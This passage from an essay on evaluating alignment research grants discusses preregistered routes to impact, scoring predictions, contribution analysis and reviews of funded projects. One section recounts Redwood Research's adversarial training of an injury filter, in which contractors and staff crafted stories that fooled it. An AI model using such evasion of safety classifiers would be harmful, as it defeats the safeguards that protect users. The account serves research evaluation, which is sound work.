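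BS = (0.0900 + 0.0441 + 0.0040 + 0.4225) / 4 ≈ 0.14

The direct route failed because no developer ran the test, but the indirect route worked as stated. The hiring was not registered in advance as a benefit, and whether it is one depends on what the new employee works on.

The team's Brier score of 0.14 is better than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% every time, and close to the 0.17 it should have expected on average if all four probabilities were exactly right. But it would have got a much better score, 0.065, if nobody had used its test, because it had predicted that use was unlikely. A funder that treated a low Brier score as a sign of success would be rewarding teams for accurately predicting their own failure.

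The score is also very weak evidence about whether 30% was a sensible estimate for the developer's step. A more pessimistic team that put that step at 10%, and so the overall chance at 7%, would have scored 0.13. Twenty similar but unrelated projects would be more informative. The chance that no developer ran any of the 20 tests would be about 1% on the team's estimate and 23% on the pessimistic team's. A funder might have 20 such projects to compare, but a single team won't.

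All four predictions depend on a valid test, and a developer that never runs the test can't change its training in response to the result, so the predictions aren't separate pieces of evidence.

### Whether the project made the difference

The other group's paper meets the registered criterion, but the group might have published much the same paper with a different test. Evaluators of public programmes often have to ask whether a result would have happened anyway, and they can't rerun history without the programme to find out. When an experiment isn't practical, *Contribution analysis* (Mayne, 2008) recommends checking the programme's theory of change against the evidence and considering what else could have influenced the result.

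The method allows a programme to be one of several causes of a result. In *Making causal claims*, Mayne (2012) calls a programme a "contributory cause" if it was a necessary part of a package of factors that together were enough to produce the result. In the invented case, the package might consist of the test, the other group's funding, its access to models and its interest in flattery.

*Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis* (Nielsen and Lemire, 2026) lists five conditions that Mayne set in 2011 for inferring a contribution. The theory of change must be plausible, the programme must have gone ahead as planned, and evidence must confirm the key steps. The evaluator must also account for other influences and rule out rival explanations. In an earlier version, reproduced in *Contribution analysis by John Mayne* (On Think Tanks, 2010), Mayne wanted at least some of the key players to agree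 with the assumptions behind the theory. For the sycophancy project, that would mean asking a developer's testing staff whether the route sounds realistic.

A review against a registered statement covers much of the first three conditions. The reviewer then has to write down a specific claim, such as "without this test, the group would not have published its comparison by month 30", and look for the evidence most likely to disprove it. For example, the group may have been building its own test, or another public test may have been good enough. The team registered a one-in-three chance that somebody else would release a similar test in time, and the reviewer can check whether anyone did. Nielsen and Lemire reproduce a table for this, in which the evaluator lists each piece of evidence, the causal link it bears on, whether it supports or contradicts the claim, and how strong it is.

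Some evaluators also attach probabilities to the evidence. Suppose the reviewer starts out 50% confident in the claim and asks to see the group's grant application, written before the test came out. The reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that the application promises a home-made test if the claim is true, and a 60% chance if it is false. Finding such a promise would lower the reviewer's confidence to 14%:

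(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.14

Finding no such promise would raise it to 69%. These inputs are guesses, but writing them down lets the team dispute them one at a time.

This takes enough effort that Delahais and Toulemonde, who have used the method on several programmes, warned that they could not promise to analyse more than a few causal questions rigorously. A small project should therefore use it only for routes that appear to have worked. The method is also better at showing that a project contributed than at showing how much.

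Contribution analysis conflicts with registration in one respect. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group, which wrote guidance on the method with experienced users, advises evaluators to work out how the change came about and then ask what part the programme played. They should keep revising the theory of change as evidence comes in until it explains what happened, rather than test it as a fixed hypothesis. This is a good way to learn from a project, but if a reviewer revised the registered route this way before scoring it, the route would always turn out to be right. The reviewer should therefore score the original statement first and put the revised explanation in a separate document.

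### Redwood Research and the injury classifier

Redwood Research, a nonprofit, has compared a finished project with its own earlier claims more openly than most alignment organisations. In 2021 it began building a filter for a language model that continues stories. The filter was meant to block every continuation in which someone gets hurt, with these injuries standing in for the catastrophes that a powerful AI must never cause. Redwood used adversarial training, in which people look for examples that fool the filter and researchers retrain it on them. It hoped that making the filter extremely reliable would require new techniques that would also help align far more capable systems.

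Redwood first reported the results in May 2022 and described the work as progress towards techniques that might substantially reduce the risk of deceptive AI. Contractors with special software needed 26 minutes to find an example that fooled the filter, up from 13. A reader who had hoped for a filter many orders of magnitude harder to fool asked whether the project had worked.

That September, Redwood Research conceded that it had fallen "well short" of its aim. Adversarial training had not reduced the rate of failures in random samples. A staff member had taken about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies, and the filter gave it a 0.1% chance of describing an injury. Redwood regretted the tone of its first report and added a note at the top.

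The project failed at the first step of its route, building a highly reliable filter, but Redwood did not think it had shown that adversarial training fails. Its instructions had led contractors to write borderline cases, so the filter was trained on few extreme ones. Redwood had retrained the filter only once while collecting examples with its best tools, and its models were too small to learn much from about 6,000 examples. A reviewer should record that the project failed as carried out and that the idea remains largely untested.

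The 2021 plan made it easier to be optimistic in the first report because it set no exact reliability target. Redwood wanted a filter that nobody could fool with any noticeable probability, but said it was unsure exactly how reliable that should be. In setting a target, the choice of measure would have mattered as much as the number. The filter would have met a target of one failure in 10,000 random samples even before adversarial training, when its estimated failure rate was 0.003%, but it would have missed a target of withstanding a day of determined attack.

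Redwood also reported learning a lot about how to run such projects. It had said in 2021 that the work suited it as a first large public project, so this benefit was partly expected, but the expectation was too vague to score.

Redwood planned to continue adversarial training on simpler tasks that a computer could check, but outside critics reported in March 2023 that it had largely dropped this work. Admitting the failure does not seem to have hurt its reputation. One reader who later looked back at the review praised Redwood for publicly correcting an overstatement and thought it had made no similar error since.

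### An outsider's review of 23 grants

Nuño Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, tried to judge other people's projects from public information. The grants came from the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, so the recipients had had at least two years to produce something. The fund had published some of its reasoning, as in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), which covers 21 grantees. Sempere ran a brief search on Google and two forums for each recipient, consulted few people, and sorted the grants as follows:

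| Result | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere left out another five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

Sempere put the grants' success rate at 30 to 40%, but 11 of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. The rate could be as high as 74% if the six grants with very little information all succeeded. Sempere at first took a lack of information as a sign of failure, but followed up on some of the grants and found that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

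The word "expected" is a bigger problem, because nobody had written down a probability of success for these grants. Sempere later explained that the standard was whether a grant achieved the purpose in the fund's published reasons, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed. That is fair to people who changed course sensibly, but it counts planned and unplanned benefits together, so the figures can't show how well the fund or its grantees predicted the outcomes.

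A reviewer may also be unable to judge the later steps of a route yet, as with the $39,000 grant for Robert Miles's videos. Average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, and Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. But Sempere thought its value probably depended on whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change in society, which was still uncertain. If the route had been registered, a reviewer could have recorded a success for audience growth and "too early to tell" for the rest.

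Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had already done such a review. Giving What We Can reports in *Effective Altruism Funds* that it evaluated the fund in 2023 and decided to rely on it for recommendations. The fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, promises to include impact assessments in its quarterly reports. EA Funds expects to publish the first one before the end of 2026 and has asked people to judge the new fund by these reports.

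### One and three years later

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, runs a grants programme that has repeatedly followed up on its projects. *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* (2025) covers two rounds of grants totalling about $3 million. Few of the projects concern alignment, and the grantees wrote most of the updates themselves, but several show how hard it can be to classify an outcome.

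One grantee campaigned for Seattle to adopt approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like. The city council put a rival system on the same ballot, although three of its members said they hoped neither would pass, and the rival narrowly won. Alexander wondered whether this was a "success" of the grant, but later in the same post he included passing the rival system in a list of what grantees have "already accomplished". A review against a registered statement would have found that the planned route failed at the ballot and that the new voting system was an unregistered effect. Even the grantee found it hard to say whether the new system was better than the old one.

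Another grantee wanted to influence how the World Health Organization chooses flu strains for vaccines. After attending its meetings, the grantee concluded that this wasn't feasible. The route to impact failed at a specific step, and knowing that is more useful to the next applicant than knowing that the grant also paid for some modelling work.

Alexander also noticed that when a project had seemed like a cool idea with no clear way to pay off, the doubt had almost always proved correct. This could be a valuable lesson for research funders, but it relies on Alexander's memory of those doubts. A dated probability for each grant would have let readers check how many of the doubtful projects had succeeded.

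### Publishing the review

Sempere wrote an assessment of each grant but published only two. Publishing the others might have distressed people who had taken a reasonable risk and failed, and a mistake could have done a grantee disproportionate harm. These concerns are serious, especially for reviews based on a quick internet search. But without the unpublished assessments, readers can't check how Sempere sorted the grants.

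Before it knows the result, a team that registers its route can agree to have the review published. It can then see the evidence and reply before the review appears. The published review should link to the original statement and its amendments. It should give the decision and evidence for every prediction, with misses and successes in the same table. If a decision depends on a confidential email, the review should say so. It should name the step that failed without grading the people involved.

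A funder should publish a list of the reviews due as well as those received. Otherwise, teams whose projects went badly can disappear from the record by not answering. Alexander's post has an entry for every project, and for some of them Alexander wrote only that he had received no update and could find nothing about the project.

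## Whether registration penalises exploratory work

The sycophancy team can name five developers, a test and a date because it already knows what it wants to measure. Many alignment projects begin before the researchers know what to measure. In an exploratory version of the invented project, two researchers suspect that models change over long conversations in ways nobody has described, and they plan to spend a year reading conversations to look for patterns. They can't say who will use the result because they don't know what it will be.

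Researchers doing exploratory work who had to register a route to impact could leave most of it blank or invent a user. The requirement might also steer funders towards projects whose routes are easy to write down, and keep researchers on a stated route after they have found a better one. These objections matter in alignment, where even John Wentworth, who is strongly committed to a long-term plan, has moved into an exploratory phase.

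### Searching without an objective

*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) makes the most general argument against fixing a goal in advance. The paper is about evolutionary computation, in which a program repeatedly varies a set of designs and keeps the ones that score best. Lehman and Stanley hypothesise that most ambitious objectives "do not illuminate a path to themselves". The designs that eventually lead to the goal often score badly at first, so a program that rewards only visible progress discards them.

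They had shown this with simulated robots in a maze. When the program kept the robots that finished closest to the exit, it solved the maze in three of 40 runs, because robots collected in dead ends near the exit. Choosing robots at random worked in four runs. When the program ignored the exit and kept the robots that finished somewhere new, it succeeded in 39.

Registering a route to impact could discourage exploratory work. A team that has to show progress towards changing a developer's training may drop a line of work that seems to lead away from that goal, even if the work is needed to reach it.

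However, the robots' success depended on the maze's walls. With two outer walls removed, so that robots could wander off into empty space, searching for novelty succeeded in only five of 100 runs, and rewarding closeness to the exit succeeded in two. Alignment research is similarly open-ended, since people can keep finding new quirks in language models for years without making any model safer. The program could also try tens of thousands of robots, whereas a funder may support a few dozen projects. The program still checked whether each robot had reached the exit, and a team can likewise explore freely while keeping a written description of what would count as success.

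### Testing before the groundwork is done

Psychologists have met a more practical version of the problem. Scheel, Tiokhin and colleagues argue in *Why Hypothesis Testers Should Spend Less Time Testing Hypotheses* (2020) that stricter rules for testing hypotheses made many researchers realise they had nothing ready to test. They lacked a "derivation chain", the sequence of theory and background assumptions that leads to a specific prediction. If any part of that sequence is weak, researchers learn little about the theory from a failed prediction. Researchers who must put an expected effect size on a form but have no basis for one tend to enter a conventional value such as "medium".

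If an exploratory team had to estimate the chance that a developer will use a pattern the team hasn't found yet, it could easily enter 30% just because other teams did. The funder would learn nothing from scoring that estimate two years later.

Scheel and colleagues want researchers to spend more time observing, defining concepts, running pilot studies and doing experiments that vary many things without a prediction. In the early 18th century, for example, Charles Dufay tested which materials could be electrified and how distance affected their attraction and repulsion. He eventually hypothesised that there are two kinds of electricity. It is hard to imagine a sensible route to impact that he could have stated before those experiments.

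Registration also takes time. In the discussion of the *Anti Publication Bias Registry*, one commenter pointed out that stating exactly which questions a study will answer is real work. The commenter thought this work was hardest to justify early in a field, when finding hypotheses matters more than testing them. A week spent on a full statement is about 2% of a year-long project but almost a quarter of a month-long one. The commenter added that registration would be worthwhile earlier if it took less effort, which is an argument for short statements.

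### What reviewers reward

Funders judge research proposals before the results are known, while most journals judge finished work. In *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, Gross and Bergstrom (2021) use a mathematical model to argue that judging proposals pushes researchers towards more cautious questions.

In the simplest example, an experiment will settle whether there is life on Mars. Before it runs, 70% of scientists are certain there is none and 30% are certain there is. The result is worth 1 to a scientist it proves wrong and 0 to one it proves right. A researcher who believes in Martian life expects the experiment to change the minds of 70% of colleagues, and so values it at 0.7. But reviewers of the proposal go by their own beliefs. If they consider only what they would learn themselves, they value the experiment at 0, because each expects to be proved right. If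 they consider what their colleagues would learn, the average value is 0.42 (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7).

A researcher with an unpopular hunch can win recognition for a surprising result but can't use the hunch to win a grant. Gross and Bergstrom expect registered reports to encourage the same caution in choosing questions, although they don't conclude that the format is bad overall. Their model compares questions of similar importance, so reviewers may still support an unlikely hunch if enough depends on it, as it does in much alignment research.

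Researchers report holding back from unconventional work. Gross and Bergstrom cite a survey of scientists who had received rapid COVID-19 grants from the Fast Grants programme. In it, 78% said that steady, unrestricted funding at their current level would lead them to change their research direction "a lot", and 44% said it would lead them to pursue hypotheses that others consider unlikely. The Scientist's *New NSF Program Supports Exploratory Research* describes how Richard Condit, a forest biologist, applied to the US National Science Foundation (NSF) for a grant to study tropical trees. The NSF called it a great idea but rejected it because Condit couldn't prove that the approach would work.

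Funders can add to the problem by averaging reviewers' scores. According to *Choose Your Moments*, agencies typically do this, which counts against novel ideas because reviewers seldom agree about them. In an experiment with a large sample, biomedical researchers preferred to fund projects that divided reviewers. The ARM Fund also averages its managers' scores, so a project with scores of 5, 5 and −3 would average 2.3 and probably miss the fund's threshold, while one with three 3s would pass.

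All of this happens without registration, because an ordinary grant application is also a proposal. A registered statement adds to the problem only if it influences who gets funded, and it can't do that if the team registers it after the funder has decided.

### Benefits outside the plan

The best evidence that useful research often helps in unexpected areas comes from medicine. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (2019), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues studied grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and patents held by private companies between 1980 and 2012. They linked each grant to the papers it funded, and those papers to the patents that cited them, regardless of which disease the patent concerned or how many years had passed. They also counted patents that cited similar papers, in case the grants merely funded research that companies would otherwise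 have paid for.

Promising research areas attract both grants and patents, so a simple comparison would have exaggerated the effect of the money. Azoulay and colleagues avoided this by using differences in funding that arose by chance. Each NIH institute funds applications in order of their scores until its budget runs out. By chance, some research areas have more applications just above the cut-off than just below it, so they receive extra money. An extra $10 million for a research area led to about 2.7 more private-sector patents, or roughly one for every two to three grants.

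The team also sorted the patents by disease, and estimated that the same $10 million produced 1.4 patents in the disease area it funded and 2.2 in other areas. These estimates are imprecise, and they add up to more than 2.7 because of how the team counted patents. A method that didn't rely on windfalls gave 2.7 in the same area and 2.3 in others. The safest conclusion is that about half of the patents were for a different disease from the one funded.

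*NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017) describes a related study by Azoulay, Li and Sampat of over 365,000 NIH grants. The study found that basic and applied research grants did not differ significantly in how often they helped to generate patents. A clear practical aim made only a small difference, with about 35% of "disease-oriented" grants leading to patents, compared with 30% of the others.

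Among 8,704 funded grants close to the cut-off, Azoulay and colleagues found no significant link between the score reviewers gave a grant and the number of papers or patents that followed. They mention another study that found a link across all funded grants. Reviewers may therefore be able to tell strong proposals from weak ones but not to rank the borderline cases.

These figures are weaker evidence of unplanned benefits than they seem, because a patent for another disease isn't necessarily a surprise. Azoulay and colleagues give the example of a cancer institute funding a study of cell division in frog embryos, which may also be relevant to regrowing tissue. The biologists who proposed such a study might have expected that from the start. The institute's disease is only a stand-in for the researchers' plans, which nobody had recorded in a form that could be compared with 30 years of patents.

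Alignment research also has far fewer potential users than medical research. Many drug companies can profit from an idea in any journal, but only a handful of developers train the most capable AI models, and they may have no commercial reason to look for a use for someone's study of long conversations. Medical spillovers also had decades to appear, which may be longer than alignment researchers have. Still, unplanned uses do occur. Google DeepMind's interpretability team set out to test sparse autoencoders, and the company ended up using the simple probes the team had included for comparison.

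To find out how often alignment work is used in ways its team didn't expect, someone would have to compare its later uses with a record of the routes the team expected. The people who most doubt that anyone can plan for impact therefore have a good reason to want registered statements, as long as funders don't use them to decide who receives money.

### Whether the usual replies survive competition for money

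The usual reply to the worry that researchers will stick to a bad route is that a registered plan can change. Keele University's guide for researchers, *Preregistration*, gives this reply. It also says, without giving evidence, that preregistration improves creativity.

Suppose that in month 5 the sycophancy team finds that a government agency may require developers to run a test like theirs. The team adds this route in an amendment and stops trying to persuade the five developers. The two events it had originally predicted about developers then don't happen, but its Brier score barely worsens because it had rated both as unlikely. The score would worsen much more if the team gave up on building a valid test, which it had rated at 70% (a squared gap of 0.49). But a funder that counts completed steps would see two failures, so a team that needs a renewal from that funder has a reason to keep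 emailing developers.

Funding can be flexible if someone has the authority to change the plan. At ARPA-E, a US government agency that funds risky energy technology, staff review each project's progress towards "go/no-go" milestones every quarter and can suggest new milestones based on what the project finds (National Academies, *An Assessment of ARPA-E*, 2017). Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, found that staff changed projects often, especially their timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. This suggests that the flexibility helped ARPA-E limit its losses more than it helped teams pursue the lucky discoveries that critics of registration worry about losing.

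A team that cannot name a user can register its work as exploratory. Exploratory work often has a definite purpose, which makes it easier to register than it sounds. Scheel and colleagues advise researchers to find the weakest link between their theory and a test and strengthen it, and they reject the idea that exploration is a mysterious search for inspiration. In the pre-mortem, the sycophancy team imagined failing because its raters couldn't tell flattery from honest persuasion. A team working on that distinction would have no obvious user at an AI company, but it could name the question that later researchers need answered.

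The label is less useful when teams compete. A reviewer may well prefer a proposal with five named developers and a 30% estimate to one marked "exploratory, user unknown", even if the estimate is a guess. Exploratory teams would then invent users, much as British researchers exaggerated in their impact statements. If funders were lenient with exploratory projects instead, teams with a clear route would call their work exploratory to avoid a later check. Prestige alone may not persuade researchers to use the label either. The journal *Cortex*, which introduced registered reports in 2013, later launched a format for exploratory research but received few suitable papers. Scheel and colleagues suspect that researchers had too little guidance on how to do such work well.

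Unplanned benefits can still count in a team's favour at the post-project review, though not towards its score for foresight. This answers the complaint that a review would ignore half of what a project achieved, but the credit comes too late to help a team win its first grant. The delay also favours established groups, which can wait years for somebody to find a use for their work.

Registration need not penalise exploratory work if the funder asks for the statement after the award and does not count failed predictions against the team. The team will still hope for another grant, so it needs some further protection.

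### Protecting exploration

One remedy is to fund exploratory work separately. In 1990 the NSF began offering Small Grants for Exploratory Research, which bypassed the usual peer review. *NSF Program Attempts To Address Concerns Of Peer Review Critics*, by Seiken, reports that programme officers could award up to $50,000 based on a proposal of two to five pages. No programme could spend more than 5% of its yearly budget on these grants.

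The Federation of American Scientists counts nearly 5,000 of these grants by 2006, averaging about $54,000, and reports that researchers tied transformative results to more than 10% of the projects. *Evaluating Transformative Research Programmes* (Wagner and Alexander, 2013) describes the evaluation that the NSF commissioned. A rate of 10% is impressive for such small grants, but showing that skipping peer review helped would require the rate for ordinary grants. The 5% was also a ceiling, so a cautious officer could spend nothing. An alignment funder that wanted to protect exploration would need to set a minimum.

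Another remedy is to judge a funder's whole portfolio instead of each project. This suits what philanthropists call hits-based giving, in which a few very large successes are meant to make up for many failures. The funder would register a prediction for the group, for example that at least one of its exploratory grants will lead to a method that a leading developer uses within five years. No team would have to claim that its own grant will produce such a method. This fits Manso's (2011) argument, cited by the National Academies, that exploration needs tolerance for failure and a long horizon, while payment by results suits small improvements to known technology.

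However, a funder needs a large portfolio to learn much from its results. If each project has an independent 3% chance of a major success, a funder with 60 projects has a 16% chance of seeing none (0.97<sup>60</sup>), and a funder with ten has a 74% chance. If funders judge only the portfolio, teams also get no feedback on their own work, and a careless team can easily go unnoticed.

The team itself could register only its question, budget and a stop condition. That takes an afternoon and doesn't force anyone to make up a probability. A reviewer could later check that the team worked on the question and stopped when it said it would, but would learn nothing about its judgement of impact. To fix this, the team can also register a switching point, the moment when exploration becomes a test and a full statement is due. That way, as soon as the team has any basis for predicting who will use its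 work, the funder learns its prediction.

### A statement for the exploratory project

The switching point and the short statement work well together. The two researchers reading long conversations might register this:

| Part | Registered wording |
|---|---|
| Question | How do models' answers change over conversations of 50 turns or more, and could any of the changes make the models less safe? |
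| Material | 2,000 conversations, of which an outsider keeps 1,000 back unread |
| Budget | Two researchers for 12 months, with exploration ending by month 8 |
| Stop condition | By the end of month 4, there is no pattern that both researchers can pick out separately in the same conversations |
| Switching point | The team wants to tell outsiders that a pattern is real, or to build something that measures it |
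| Prediction | A 40% chance of reaching the switching point by month 8 |

Suppose that in month 7 they notice that models stop repeating a safety warning once the user has ignored it several times. This is the switching point, so before opening the other 1,000 conversations, they define the pattern, say how large an effect would confirm it and choose a statistical test that a fluke would have only a 5% chance of passing on those conversations. They also write down a route to impact, because they can now name a user, such as a developer's testing staff, and a decision, such as training the model to repeat the warning before it helps with anything dangerous.

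The funder should promise to pay both researchers for the full year even if they meet the stop condition. Otherwise, they would lose their jobs if they admitted in month 4 that they had found nothing, so they would be likely to report a finding anyway. With their salaries safe, they can publish a list of what they looked for and move to another question. The funder risks only four months' pay on a search that fails.

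A funder with ten such projects, all with similar estimates, could check whether about four reached their switching points. It could also compare how often the routes written at that stage later worked with how often routes did for teams that had a plan from the start.

To stop other teams from using the short form to avoid scrutiny, the outsider named in the statement could ask, before the work begins, whether the team can already describe what it will measure. The original sycophancy team can, so it would have to register its whole route, while the two researchers can't and could use the short form.
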